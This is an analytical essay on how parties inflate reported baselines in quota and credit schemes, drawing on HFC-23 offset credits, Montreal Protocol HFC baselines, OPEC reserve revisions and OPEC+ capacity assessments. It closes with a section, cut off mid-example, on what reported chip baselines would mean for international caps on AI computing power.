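A plant that stops for a few weeks may only be doing its yearly maintenance at the cheapest time. And if it had stopped making HCFC-22 that it could sell, its customers would presumably have bought from someone else. The effect of the extra output on emissions depends on what it replaced. Suppose a plant with credits and 3 per cent waste makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 that a newer plant would otherwise have made, venting its waste at a rate of 2 per cent. HFC-23 emissions fall by 20 tonnes, but the CDM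 issues credits for 30. If nobody would have made the 1,000 tonnes without the credits, emissions don't fall at all, and the CDM still issues credits for 30 tonnes.

HCFC-22 prices in China suggest that at least some of the output was surplus. They fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, a record low, even though raw materials had become more expensive. Two factories told a trade magazine that they could no longer profit at that price. Plants with credits could afford to keep selling, but the financial crisis and the many new factories would also have pushed prices down.

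Plants that kept up their output in 2009 and 2010 to earn credits would also have raised their country's HCFC baseline under the Montreal Protocol. The credits also made it difficult to offer plants enough money to shut down, according to Multilateral Fund staff quoted by EIA, because the credits were worth more than the HCFC production.

### The World Bank's defence

The World Bank had a large interest in the outcome because its carbon fund had contracted in 2006 to buy almost 130 million credits for €775 million from two Chinese plants, one of them Changshu 3F. The Bank called CDM Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic", as Eco-Business reported in *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, and said that the analysis ignored operating conditions and technical capacity. It also strongly denied trying to block reform, according to Inside Climate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy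 Over Suspect Carbon Credits* (2010).

Its main factual argument was that plants outside the CDM were even less efficient, with an average waste rate of 3.7 per cent. If so, plants with credits were unlikely to be producing extra HFC-23 on purpose. But nobody had measured that rate at the plants. Researchers had estimated the world's HFC-23 emissions from air samples, subtracted what developed countries reported, assumed that CDM plants destroyed all of theirs, and attributed the rest to the other plants. Any unreported emissions elsewhere would therefore make the estimated rate for those plants too high. The lead researcher told EIA that his team had not tried to verify actual waste rates.

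When the board was choosing the ceiling, project owners had similarly argued that their plants could not match the waste rate of about 1.3 per cent at a plant owned by the American chemical company DuPont. They were replying to DuPont, which wanted the CDM to pay only up to the waste rate of the best plants. The owners may have been right about many old plants, since equipment affects the waste rate, but Changshu Haike later went below DuPont's rate for five months.

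*Baselines for Greenhouse Gas Reductions* (Chomitz 1998), a draft written for the World Bank's carbon offsets unit, had already warned that buyers and sellers of credits both gain from a baseline that is too high, because the seller gets more credits and the buyer may get them more cheaply.

### The board's investigation

In mid-2010 the CDM board asked its Methodologies Panel to investigate, and by late August it was holding back more than 9 million credits from six projects. It asked plants how much they had produced and sold each month since 2000, whether they had sold, stored or destroyed all their HCFC-22, and why their waste rates had changed.

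In November the Panel reported that CDM Watch's claims about particular plants were correct but that not all plants behaved this way. It agreed that the credits strongly discouraged plants from reducing waste below the ceiling. It doubted that plants were making HCFC-22 only to get the waste, because demand for HCFC-22 was still far above the amount that could earn credits. But it could not rule out that plants with credits had taken business from newer and cleaner ones, since Chinese factories were running at only 60 to 70 per cent of capacity in 2008.

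The Panel concluded that the method could overestimate baselines, but its information was not accurate enough to identify the plants where this had happened. Judging the owners' conduct was outside its remit. The board therefore had good grounds for changing the rules, but the Panel had not found that any plant had cheated.

The board had suspended the method in 2010. In May 2011 the Panel proposed a new ceiling of either 1 or 1.4 per cent, according to CDM Watch (2011). CDM Watch had proposed 0.2 per cent, which it calculated would cover a plant's running costs even at a credit price of $1. In November the board approved a revision that set the ceiling at 1 per cent. The revision cut the number of credits by two thirds, EIA reported in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011).

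The new ceiling cuts the example plant's credits from 3.51 million to 1.17 million. Because even the cleanest plant was above 1 per cent, no plant could gain by producing more waste per tonne of HCFC-22. But at €10 a credit, a plant would still have earned €1.17 for each kilogram of HCFC-22 it made, so it had a reason to keep its output high. With a ceiling of 0.2 per cent, it would have earned only €0.23 per kilogram.

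The revision also took effect late, because plants kept the old ceiling until their first crediting period ended. For most Chinese plants, that was between 2013 and 2016.

### Whether the board could have refused to pay

Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, argues that a better ceiling would not have solved the underlying problem, which is that the owner decides whether to build the factory before the board decides whether to pay. Suppose a plant would emit 1,000,000 tonnes (CO2 equivalent) a year without an incinerator and 10,000 with one, while emissions would be 5,000 tonnes if the owner did something else with the money. The plant is profitable only with credits, so the board would like to deter the owner by announcing that it will not pay. Once the plant is running, though, refusing would mean emissions of 1,000,000 tonnes instead of 10,000, so the board pays, and the owner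 builds the plant knowing that it will.

In this model the board knows the correct baseline, so better information doesn't help. Repeating the game doesn't help either, because an owner who always builds gets the highest payoff every time. Calel's preferred remedies are to make the board's refusals credible or to pay for destruction through a fund instead of credits.

The model leaves out what buyers do with the credits. If the board issues the credits, the owner sells 990,000 of them, and the buyers can emit that many more tonnes. Total emissions are then 10,000 + 990,000 = 1,000,000 tonnes, the same as if the board had refused. A board that counted the buyers' emissions as well as the plant's would have no reason to give in. In practice, the CDM board kept new plants out and suspended the method. But Calel was right that refusing does visible harm, since the new plants vented their waste.

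### Whether the plants received too many credits overall

The limits could also leave a plant with too few credits. Suppose a plant would have produced 400 tonnes of HFC-23 a year without the CDM because its business was growing, but the limits allow it credits for only 300. If it destroys all 400, it earns no credits for 100 of those tonnes, even though destroying them also benefits the climate.

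Munnings and colleagues, at the American research institute Resources for the Future, tried to weigh these unpaid cuts against the unearned credits. They covered 12 projects from 2006 to 2013, 11 in China and one in Mexico. They projected each plant's HFC-23 forward from its 2002 level under three assumptions about growth without the CDM, and compared those projections with the plant's actual limits. The table gives their results in tonnes of HFC-23.

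| Growth without the CDM | Credited but not a real cut | Cut but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They consider the intermediate case a reasonable guide and conclude that the errors roughly cancelled out. They also ran a version in which two plants would have produced no HFC-23 without the credits. With low growth, that version gives a net increase equivalent to 147 million tonnes of CO2.

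The assumptions happen to make the middle row balance almost perfectly. The intermediate growth rate, 4.6 per cent a year until 2008 and zero afterwards, came from a single expert. The low case assumes that plants would have started installing incinerators in 2005 without being paid, though the study found no plant in a developing country that had done so. The high case applies growth rates for the whole industry to old plants, although new factories accounted for much of that growth.

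More importantly, the projections start from each plant's waste in 2002 and don't allow for the improvement that the credits discouraged. Suppose that without the CDM the plants would have cut their waste rates by a third, about the gap between Changshu Haike's ceiling and its rate without credits. In the intermediate case, they would then have produced about 27,700 tonnes of HFC-23 instead of 41,500, and would have received roughly 160 million credits too many.

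The credits also understated the benefit of real cuts, because scientists later raised the warming factor of HFC-23 from 11,700 to 14,800. Each tonne that a plant actually kept out of the air therefore prevented about a quarter more warming than its credits reflected. In the intermediate case, this adds about 110 million tonnes to the benefit. The study makes a good case that unpaid cuts were large, but it can't show that the credits were sound on average.

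### Russian plants without a ceiling

Russia's chemical plants earned credits through Joint Implementation, Kyoto's parallel scheme for projects in countries that had emission limits. Russia had surplus allowances, so it had little reason to check these projects carefully. National governments themselves regulated 97 per cent of the projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*.

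Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another very strong greenhouse gas. They found that waste gas rose dramatically between 2008 and 2013 at two plants, one in the Kirov region and one run by HaloPolymer, as Scientific American reported in *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Waste gas jumped in all three projects at once in 2011, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. It reached levels never seen before just when the plants became able to earn credits for producing more of it.

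The plants' output of their main products did not rise in proportion to their waste (*Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities*, Physics Today, 2015). This rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the plants produced more waste because they had more orders. A technical fault could raise the waste rate at one plant, but is unlikely to have done so in three projects in the same year.

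This is the clearest evidence that credits led factories to produce more waste gas, but Kollmuss said researchers "can not prove the fraud" and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings.

Chinese plants under the CDM mostly kept their waste rates near a level they had reached before the credits, while the Russian plants far exceeded their pre-credit levels. This suggests that the CDM's ceilings, despite their faults, prevented larger increases.

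### When the payments stopped

The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had done the same a few months earlier. Munnings and colleagues think that bans based purely on over-crediting were probably unjustified, because they ignored the unpaid cuts. The bans also created a risk that plants would vent the gas, because a plant that earned nothing from destroying it could save money by venting. The incinerators were already in place and cost less than €0.10 per tonne of CO2 equivalent to run, according to Öko-Institut (2014), so the saving would have been small. If all the CDM plants had switched off their incinerators, they would have emitted the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

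China responded by subsidizing plants that had been in the CDM, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required countries that have joined it to make their plants destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", although China joined only in 2021. The requirement also covers new plants, which the CDM did not.

This should have nearly ended the emissions, and national reports implied that they fell by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Air samples from AGAGE, an international network of monitoring stations, showed emissions rising instead, to a record of about 17,000 tonnes in 2019. By 2023 they had fallen to about 14,000 tonnes, equivalent to roughly 200 million tonnes of CO2, but were still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China, where much of the world's HCFC-22 is made,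 were also well above the reported figures.

These measurements show that a lot of HFC-23 is escaping, but not that factories are producing extra. A plant emits the HFC-23 it makes minus what it destroys, so readings at a monitoring station can't distinguish an idle incinerator from a higher waste rate. Plants that made extra gas for credits burned it, so it never showed up in the air. The harm came from the carbon dioxide that the credits allowed their buyers to emit.

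The incentive to misreport has also reversed. Plants seeking credits gained from recording a lot of waste and destroying all of it, but a plant that has to pay for destruction gains from recording little waste or claiming to have burned gas that it vented. Checking for this requires records of the incinerator's running hours and fuel use, as well as the plant's HCFC-22 output and waste rate.

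## Ways to check a baseline and to make inflation unprofitable

Air samples showed that factories were releasing far more HFC-23 than countries had reported. Such samples are much less useful for checking a country's HFC consumption baseline, because they measure what escapes into the air, while the baseline depends on what the country bought.

### What air measurements can show

Scientists estimate the world's emissions of a gas from how fast its concentration rises and how long it lasts in the air. *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a chapter by Liang, Rigby and colleagues in the Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment, puts world HFC emissions in 2020 at 1.22 billion CO2-equivalent tonnes, give or take 4 per cent. To estimate one country's emissions, scientists need stations or aircraft near enough to measure the gas before it mixes, and a weather model to trace it back to its source.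 The uncertainty in these national estimates varies a lot, and most of it comes from the model and the weather data.

| Country, gas and year | Estimated emissions, thousand tonnes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| China, HFC-32, 2017 | 11.3 | 10.5–12.0 |
| China, HFC-125, 2017 | 10.8 | 9.7–11.9 |
| India, HFC-125, 2016 | 6.4 | 5.2–7.8 |
| India, HFC-143a, 2016 | 0.8 | 0.4–1.2 |

The Indian figures come from research flights in a single summer. For South Africa, researchers measured emissions around Cape Point and scaled them up by population. Most developing countries have no estimate. Liang and colleagues could not assign about 40 per cent of the world's HFC emissions (excluding HFC-23) to any country that reports its emissions or that scientists monitor. An updated assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

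Coverage won't improve quickly. Delegates discussed pilot monitoring sites in July 2026, IISD reported, but in November the parties failed to agree on arrangements for the countries that would host new stations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they did adopt a decision that encourages countries to share HFC-23 measurements voluntarily.

Even perfect coverage would not solve the problem of delay, since an HFC can escape anywhere from months to decades after it is made. Suppose a country's equipment holds 1,000 tonnes of an HFC and leaks a tenth of it each year, and the country imports 100 tonnes a year to replace the loss. It then raises imports to 130 tonnes in each of three baseline years. If importers keep the extra gas in cylinders, emissions don't change. If they put it into new equipment, that equipment holds about 81 tonnes after three years, and yearly emissions rise from 100 tonnes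 to about 108. The 30 per cent rise in consumption raises emissions by only about 8 per cent, which is within the uncertainty for HFC-125 in China, one of the better-monitored countries. It would be just as hard to detect a country that reported the extra 30 tonnes a year without importing them.

Atmospheric measurements are best at exposing false reports when the true figure should be close to zero. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 for years when scientists noticed that emissions were rising. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and the emissions then fell substantially. To detect an inflated baseline, scientists would have to notice that the air contains less gas than the reported figures imply, which is harder.

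Air measurements can reveal an error in a reported inventory when the error is large and lasts. Australia's inventory had about twice as much HFC-125 as air measurements implied, but only a third to a half as much HFC-32 and HFC-143a. Errors in both directions suggest that Australia misjudged which gases its equipment contained, not that it wanted a higher total.

The United Arab Emirates reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent for 2024, which equals about an eighth of the world's HFC emissions in 2020. If the country really used that much every year, its emissions would eventually be easy to detect, but an error in a single year's figure would be very hard to detect from emissions.

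### Documents, partners, surveys and audits

The other checks look for the gas itself or for the paperwork that came with it. Each can catch errors that the others miss.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, licences and customs papers | Wrong units, double counting, invented imports | Smuggled gas, forged papers, real purchases made to raise the baseline |
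| Trading partners' records | Imports that only one side recorded | Gas that came through a third country |
| Surveys of users | Imports that customs never recorded | Gas that arrived before the baseline period, exaggerated answers |
| Independent audits | Most errors in the books, and hidden stocks if the auditor visits warehouses in time | Trade that left no records |
| Air measurements | Large errors that last for years | Stockpiles, brief rises, anything in an unmonitored country |

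None of these checks establishes why an importer bought the gas. Counting stocks at the start and end of the baseline period would help most, because it would show how much of the extra gas nobody needed yet. An auditor who arrives three years later has to rely on importers' memories or any stock records they kept.

Trading partners' records are the easiest independent check, but countries make little use of them. Every year the Ozone Secretariat offers exporting countries a summary of what importers say they bought from them. It reports that importers named 71 countries as sources in 2024, but only 25 had asked for the summary. The world totals for reported imports and exports also don't match.

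| Year | Reported exports, tonnes | Reported imports, tonnes | Imports lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 562,754 | 477,686 | 15% |
| 2021 | 649,549 | 537,246 | 17% |
| 2022 | 730,050 | 662,757 | 9% |
| 2024 | 642,927 | 607,251 | 6% |

If importing countries had widely invented HFC imports in 2020–2022, their reported total should have exceeded the exporters' total. Instead it was well below, which fits the explanation that weak customs records missed gas. This test is rough because the totals cover all the chemicals the treaty controls, some countries had not yet joined the Kigali Amendment, and importers and exporters can count gas at sea in December in different years. A few countries could also have inflated their figures without changing the world total much.

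Audits have sometimes changed the figures a lot. Verification programmes led to revised data on HCFC-22 output and its by-product HFC-23, correcting errors that nobody had found by reading the national reports alone. These revisions are part of the reason Liang and colleagues give much higher HFC-23 emissions for 2014 and 2015 than the previous assessment did.

### Using years that are already over

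Using a past period as the baseline removes the reason to buy or produce more to raise it, because nobody can change what they have already bought or produced. It doesn't prevent false records, and it disadvantages anyone who has grown since. The European Union and the United States both used past years to divide HFC allowances among firms.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Years that set existing firms' first shares | Average of 2009–2012 | Average of the firm's three highest years in 2011–2019 |
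| Later shares | Recalculated every three years from lawful sales since 2015 | Same years again for 2024 |
| New entrants | About 11 per cent of the total, plus amounts that existing firms don't get | A small reserve, with at most 200,000 CO2-equivalent tonnes per firm |
| Penalties | Next quota falls by twice any excess sales; member states set penalties for false reports | The EPA can revoke or withhold allowances, or ban a firm, for false or misleading information |

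The EU adopted these rules in its 2014 regulation on fluorinated gases, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2012. A firm that read the proposal had only a few weeks left to raise its average. HFC imports jumped in 2014 as firms stocked up before the limits began in 2015. The stockpiled gas made the first limits easier to cope with but could not raise any firm's baseline, as it could have under a rule like Kigali's.

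The American formula favours firms with uneven imports. Suppose two importers each brought in 90 tonnes over the nine years. One imported 10 tonnes every year, while the other imported 20 tonnes in three of the years and 5 in each of the other six. The first gets a baseline of 10 tonnes and the second gets 20. If the formula had been announced in advance, firms would have had an incentive to concentrate their imports in three years.

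Firms that had grown recently did worst. The importer IGas sued the EPA to make it count 2020 as well, but a federal appeals court ruled for the agency in 2025.

The EU's later recalculations bring back some of the incentive, because a firm that leaves part of its quota unused risks a smaller share next time. It can defend its share by selling gas it would have preferred to hold back. The damage is limited, since a firm can't lawfully sell more than its quota and the EU total is fixed.

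New entrants have no past sales, so the EU divided the quota reserved for them according to what each firm applied for, up to a maximum. An owner could therefore get more quota by registering several companies. In 2019 the Commission started to treat companies with the same beneficial owner as a single applicant. The EPA anticipated the problem and excluded applicants with ownership or family ties to firms that already had allowances.

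False historical data are harder to punish than excess sales, because the authority has to reconstruct old records. American rules require yearly outside audits of many firms, and the EU requires auditors to check larger firms' reports. These checks make current figures more reliable, but they began after most of the years used to set the first shares.

### Longer averages and the lower of two figures

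If the baseline is fixed only once, averaging it over more years reduces the gain from each extra tonne a party reports. The EU's four-year average has a mild version of this effect.

A longer averaging period hurts parties whose consumption is growing. If a country's consumption rises steadily from 40 tonnes to 100 over seven years, it averages 90 tonnes over the last three years but only 70 over all seven. This objection is serious for HFCs in poor, hot countries. Negotiators could allow such countries more than 100 per cent of the longer average, which would restore the tonnage without restoring the incentive to inflate any one year's figure.

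If a baseline is the lower of two figures, a party has to raise both to gain anything. The old CFC freeze and the CDM's ceilings worked this way. The rule is strongest when someone else supplies the second figure. If a country's HFC baseline used the lower of its own import figures and its suppliers' export figures, the country would gain nothing by inventing imports unless its suppliers also overstated their exports. Real stockpiling would still raise the baseline, since both sides would record the shipments.

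The countries most harmed would be those whose suppliers keep poor records or whose gas arrives through a neighbouring country, and Mali may be one of them. These countries would need a way to appeal, which would bring back the arguments over invoices.

### Benchmarks and absolute limits

A benchmark gives every producer the same allowance per unit of output, so a producer can no longer get a larger allowance by wasting more. Since 2013 the EU's carbon market has given many factories free allowances equal to a benchmark multiplied by past output. The benchmark usually started from the average emissions per unit of output of the cleanest tenth of factories making the same product.

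The first benchmark for cement clinker was 0.766 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. Suppose two plants each made a million tonnes of clinker, one emitting 900,000 tonnes of CO2 and the other 750,000. Under the benchmark, both would get 766,000 allowances. If allocations were based on past emissions, the dirtier plant would get 150,000 more than the cleaner one. Benchmarks disadvantage old plants, and the authority can set them only for products similar enough to compare.

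Firms can still inflate their output. Under the rules for 2013–2020, a factory that produced less than half of its historical output lost half its free allowances for the next year. Branger and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied 246 clinker plants and estimated that the thresholds led them to make an extra 5.8 million tonnes of clinker in 2012, about 5 per cent of EU output. This is some of the best evidence that firms raise real output to get allowances. The rule was meant to reduce over-allocation, but it encouraged overproduction because a plant just below the threshold could keep half its allowances by producing slightly more.

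As a remedy, Branger and colleagues examined adjusting allowances in proportion to output, without thresholds. They estimated that this would have cut over-allocation by another 40 million allowances. A factory would still gain a little from each extra tonne, but one more tonne could no longer save it from losing half its allocation.

An absolute limit ignores past figures, so a party gains nothing by reporting a higher one, but heavy users lose so much that they may not join. Suppose the Kigali Amendment had allowed each country 0.3 CO2-equivalent tonnes of HFCs per person. China's limit would have been about 420 million tonnes, well below the 572 million it consumed in 2024, while India's would have been more than six times its consumption that year, leaving it a large surplus. Absolute limits are easier to accept for small amounts, as with the Multilateral Fund's fixed grants for countries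 with small servicing sectors.

### Taking allowances back

Recovery makes a false report less attractive only if the party loses more than it gained. If an authority catches a cheat with probability p and takes back k times the false allowances, then:

- false reporting pays on average if p × k < 1

If a cheat who is caught repays only the gain (k = 1), lying is profitable unless the authority catches everyone. If the cheat repays twice the gain (k = 2), the authority has to catch half of all cheats to remove the expected profit. The EU takes back twice the excess when a firm sells too much, but excess sales are fairly easy to see in the firm's yearly report. False figures from ten years ago are far less likely to be discovered, so they would need a much larger multiple.

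Recovering excess allowances can hurt honest parties too. A country that corrects an accidental overstatement shouldn't face the same penalty as one that an inspector catches, or it will keep the mistake to itself. The Montreal Protocol's procedures for revising a baseline contain no such penalty, yet few countries volunteer a lower figure. A sensible rule would cancel the excess allowances in both cases but penalize only false reports that somebody else discovers.

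### OPEC's reserves in the 1980s

States that divide a market among themselves have the same problem, but with no authority above them. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, began setting individual production quotas for its members in 1982. Over the next few years, six of them reported far larger oil reserves, according to BP's yearly statistical review.

| Country | Year of the jump | Before, billion barrels | After | Increase |
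|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 67.0 | 92.7 | 38% |
| Venezuela | 1985 | 28.0 | 54.5 | 95% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 33.0 | 97.2 | 195% |
| Iran | 1986 | 59.0 | 92.9 | 57% |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 39% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 169.6 | 255.0 | 50% |

The six jumps total about 264 billion barrels, and discoveries came nowhere near that amount. Members had discussed reserves as one basis for quotas, so each had a reason to raise its figure when others did. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two veterans of the oil industry, argued in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) that the countries had raised their figures only to get larger quotas.

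The Emirates also went on reporting about 98 billion barrels for three decades, although they were pumping oil the whole time. In 2006 the trade newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported that internal Kuwaiti records showed about 48 billion barrels, roughly half the official figure. If those records were right, some officials knew of a lower estimate by the early 2000s, but the records can't show what the officials who raised the figure in 1984 believed.

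The defence is that the old figures were too low. Foreign oil companies had made many of the estimates before governments nationalised the industry, and had reasons to be cautious. Better methods also let producers recover more from the same field. Saudi Arabia has the strongest evidence for this defence. In 2019 it published an audit by the American consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton that put its reserves at about 263 billion barrels, more than it had reported in 1988, after thirty years of heavy production.

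Larger reported reserves did not automatically bring larger quotas either, and OPEC never adopted a formula that tied one to the other. The Emirates' quota was 950,000 barrels a day when they tripled their reported reserves in 1986, and 948,000 two years later. Iraq got the same quota as Iran in 1988, after their war, more for political reasons than geological ones. Given the timing, quotas were a likely motive for at least some of the revisions, but the Saudi audit shows that a conveniently timed revision can still be roughly correct.

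### Outside assessors for OPEC+

In November 2025 OPEC+, the wider group that includes Russia and other allies, agreed to have outsiders assess how much each member can produce and to use the results as baselines for 2027. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), capacity means the average daily amount of crude that a country could reach within 90 days and keep up for a year, with planned maintenance included. The assessors also consider planned drilling and new projects, and members can repeat the assessment every year.

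Measuring capacity instead of output removes a country's reason to pump too much oil during the assessment. But it gives the country a reason to build wells it may not be allowed to use and to present optimistic drilling plans. Saudi Arabia's energy minister saw the reward for investment as an advantage. Because the assessment can be repeated yearly, a country that adds capacity has to wait only until the next round for a higher baseline.

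Iran, which is under sanctions, got a different rule. Its 2027 capacity would equal its average output in August to October 2026, as estimated by outside sources such as Argus. OPEC+ announced this eight months before the period began. One extra barrel a day for those three months would raise the baseline by a barrel a day for all of 2027, or about four barrels for each one pumped. The outside estimates guard against false reports but not against real extra output. (The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, has probably affected Iran's output far more than this incentive.)

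DeGolyer and MacNaughton carried out the main assessment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*. A firm from outside the United States was to assess Russia and Venezuela. OPEC's secretary-general called the process independent and objective, but several members disputed the results before the group could use them.

Iraq objected most strongly to its capacity figure, and Kazakhstan also considered its own too low. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that the consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, while Hürriyet Daily News gave 5 million and said that Iraq claimed 5.2 million. Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, according to The National's *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026). If these reports are right, Iraq wants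 a quota well above even its own estimate of what it can sustain, so a better measurement wouldn't settle the dispute.

On 29 November 2026 OPEC+ postponed its decision on production capacity. Members have until the end of March 2027 for further talks, and ministers plan to decide by 6 June, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). The old arrangements remain until ministers decide, and delegates expected output targets to stay unchanged for the first quarter of 2027.

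The war has made capacity harder to judge, because members whose output has fallen can say the fall is temporary. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 million. An assessor has to estimate how much of that gap would close within 90 days, which depends partly on Ukrainian attacks.

An outside assessor can tell a government that its figure is too high, but can't make it accept a smaller share, because members can leave. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it wanted, and the United Arab Emirates left in May 2026 over its quota, which reduced OPEC+ to 21 members. Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) reported that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that Iraq's oil ministry denied this.

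### Which rules have the best evidence

The first safeguard is to base baselines on past years, because parties can't increase their real activity in years that are already over. Firms in the EU stockpiled heavily in 2014, but this had no effect on their baselines. The rule is also practical, since the EU, the United States and the parties at Doha all agreed on years that were over or nearly over.

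Ceilings, including rules that take the lower of two figures, come second. Chinese plants with a ceiling on their HFC-23 credits mostly stayed near it, while Russian plants without one produced far more waste gas than before. The two groups differed in other ways, but the contrast is large. Absolute limits work the same way but have been tried less often, because heavy users seldom agree to them.

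Benchmarks rank third. They clearly remove the reward for polluting more per tonne of product, but the clinker study also clearly shows that firms will then raise output if the rules make it worthwhile. Longer averages rank below benchmarks because the case for them is mostly arithmetic. The arithmetic is sound for a baseline fixed once, but nobody seems to have compared similar parties under short and long averages.

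Recovering money has the weakest evidence as a deterrent. The example of the American paper mills shows that an enforcer with legal powers can do it, but not how many other firms behaved better as a result. Outside assessment like that in OPEC+ can't be ranked yet because no quota has depended on it.

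## What reported baselines would mean for caps on AI computing power

No international agreement limits the computing power, or "compute", that states may use for AI, and the most detailed draft agreement would not base its limits on states' own reports. An agreement also looks distant. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that the two countries might never achieve a limit that each could verify.

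Governments that want to cap AI computing power may well use reported baselines, as they did for HFCs and greenhouse gases. Some proposals for regulating AI companies already tie a firm's allowance to its total compute.

### What sets the limit in current proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors to approve runs above 10²². These thresholds are the same for every state, however many chips it owns. States would also have to declare every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. *An international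 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed a fixed threshold.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI.

Two reports from July 2025 cover how to check an agreement, not how to set its limits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by RAND researchers, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely separate ways to check large-scale computing, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. Many of the technical ones do not exist yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack (2025) also finds workable approaches, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons.

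Reported totals matter in proposals for American companies that set percentages of a firm's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that firms use at most 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests minimum shares, such as 70 per cent for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work that the firm publishes, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else.

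The United States briefly had a rule of this kind for chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped the compute that most countries could import, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). The cap for a typical country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Large American cloud companies could get permission to exceed it if they kept at least half of their own total compute in the United States, no more than 25 per cent in countries other than the US and its close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country in that group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before firms had to comply.

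| Proposal or rule | What sets the limit | Does a higher reported total raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Miotti | A fixed threshold | No |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Certified national regulation | No |
| US export rule, for countries | An amount chosen by the US government | No |
| US export rule, for cloud companies | Shares of the firm's total compute | Yes |
| Larsen and Dean | 15% of the firm's compute | Yes |
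| Lifland and colleagues | What remains after two minimum shares | Yes |

None of these limits is a quota negotiated among states, as OPEC's quotas are. The three that depend on a reported total use the firm's current compute, so their baselines move, as those in electricity markets do, whereas the Kigali Amendment's baselines are fixed.

### Why states might want a baseline

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If every state cut its holdings by 10 per cent, the US would keep its lead of five to one over China. The US would probably accept that much more readily than an equal ceiling for both countries. China would have reason to report a high figure, ask for a later counting date or reject the formula.

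Arms control offers a precedent for freezing holdings at their existing level. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to trust the other's report. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't count the chips inside.

### What a state could report

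A compute baseline could measure at least four things:

- chips held = the number of AI chips of each type in the state on a given day
- peak computing capacity = the number of chips of each type × their maximum speed, added up
- computation performed = peak capacity × time × the share of capacity in use
- data centres under construction = the chips or electrical power that their owners plan to install

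Analysts usually express capacity in H100-equivalents, but they don't all calculate them the same way. Scher and colleagues use the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 is about twice as fast. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but gets no faster at 8 counts as one H100 by the first measure and half of one by the second, so a state with many such chips would gain a lot by arguing for 16 bits. Neither measure covers memory or software, which ChinaTalk considers critical to a chip's usefulness.

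The treaty would also have to specify who reports each chip, because AI developers mostly rent theirs. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If owners and renters both report the same chips, the national total is too high even if nobody lies, as with Zambia's double-counted refrigerants. Two states could also count the same chips, for example if an American company runs them in a Malaysian data centre. Reporting by location would avoid this.

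### Three hundred thousand chips that don't exist

Suppose a state holds 1.0 million chips, all of the same type, but reports 1.3 million. A treaty then limits each state to 10 per cent below its baseline:

- allowance after an honest report = 1.0 million × 90% = 900,000
- allowance after the false report = 1.3 million × 90% = 1.17 million

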